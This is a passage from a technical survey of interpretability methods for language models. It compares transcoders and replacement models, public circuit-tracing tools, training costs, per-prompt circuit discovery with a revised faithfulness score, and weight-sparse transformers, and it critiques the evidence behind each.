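Transcoders still capture common two-word phrases better than neurons do. They had a feature for about three quarters of 1,500 such phrases, while almost none had a matching neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined only two cross-layer transcoders. In both, features that relied more on writing to later layers resembled single neurons less. The researchers take this as a tentative sign of unfaithfulness, but a feature that combines the work of several layers would not be expected to match one neuron.

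A replacement model can produce the same output as the original by a different method, as the Boolean example shows, so high agreement between outputs doesn't establish that the two work the same way. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token 98.7% of the time on the paper's own test prompts, and concludes that poor decomposition cannot explain why one kind of circuit is missing at that size. The agreement figure alone is not enough to support that conclusion, and it isn't comparable with the 50% in *Circuit Tracing*, which comes from deliberately difficult text.

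### Public tools

Ameisen and colleagues worked on models whose weights Anthropic does not release. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) let other researchers produce attribution graphs for open models and explore them on the website Neuronpedia. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the graph from an existing set of transcoders and lets users test the graph by changing features.

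Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a 2-billion-parameter model and 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one. Once trained, a transcoder can be reused for any number of prompts, whereas an Edge Pruning run yields one circuit. With *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, training took 17 hours on eight H100s for a model with about a billion parameters. The library's graphs for this model and GPT-2 have replacement scores of about 0.8.

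Grouping features by hand also takes time, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to automate part of it.

### Explaining one prompt inside the original model

In *Query Circuits*, first released in September 2025, Wu and Barez also focus on single prompts but return to the edges of the original model. Their method doesn't need a transcoder, which takes compute to train and may not work the way the model does. However, the original model's units are hard to interpret, and the method again requires a corrupted prompt.

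Existing methods did badly on single prompts. On IOI, a 1,000-edge circuit that EAP-IG found for one prompt recovered less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on that prompt, while a circuit of the same size found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% on the dataset. Averaging over many prompts cancels accidental high scores, which isn't possible with a single prompt.

The usual faithfulness score was also unstable. On one multiple-choice question, the model scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and a circuit scored 0.10. Its faithfulness is 0.26/0.12, or about 2.2, because the denominator is so small. Wu and Barez replace the score f with

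1 − min( |1 − f|, 1 )

which is 1 for a perfect match and can't fall below 0. The circuit above gets 0, since it misses the model's score by more than the whole gap between the two prompts.

One way to find better circuits is to write nine paraphrases of the prompt, run EAP-IG on all ten versions, test each resulting circuit on the original prompt, and keep the best. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, this method reached an average score of 0.6 with 5,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. EAP-IG on the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges for the same score.

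Part of this gain could be luck. The method tries ten circuits on one prompt and reports the best result on that same prompt, so it will sometimes keep a circuit that happens to give the right output. Wu and Barez looked for signs of a shared mechanism and found that the circuits for one IOI prompt, each with 500 edges, had 66 edges in common. That is far more than random choice would give, but circuits that EAP-IG finds for similar sentences should overlap anyway. Testing the chosen circuit on a paraphrase not used in the search would be more convincing.

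### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from November 2025, OpenAI researchers changed the model itself instead of building a replacement. Their models have so few non-zero weights that each part connects to few others, so the circuit for a task has few edges. Researchers can analyze these models without a dictionary, which rules out reconstruction errors and steps that occur only in a replacement model.

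The circuits still come from pruning, and Drori showed that pruning can create a behaviour the model never had. The approach also requires training a new model. A circuit found in that model explains how it does a task, but an ordinary transformer with the same ability may do the task differently.
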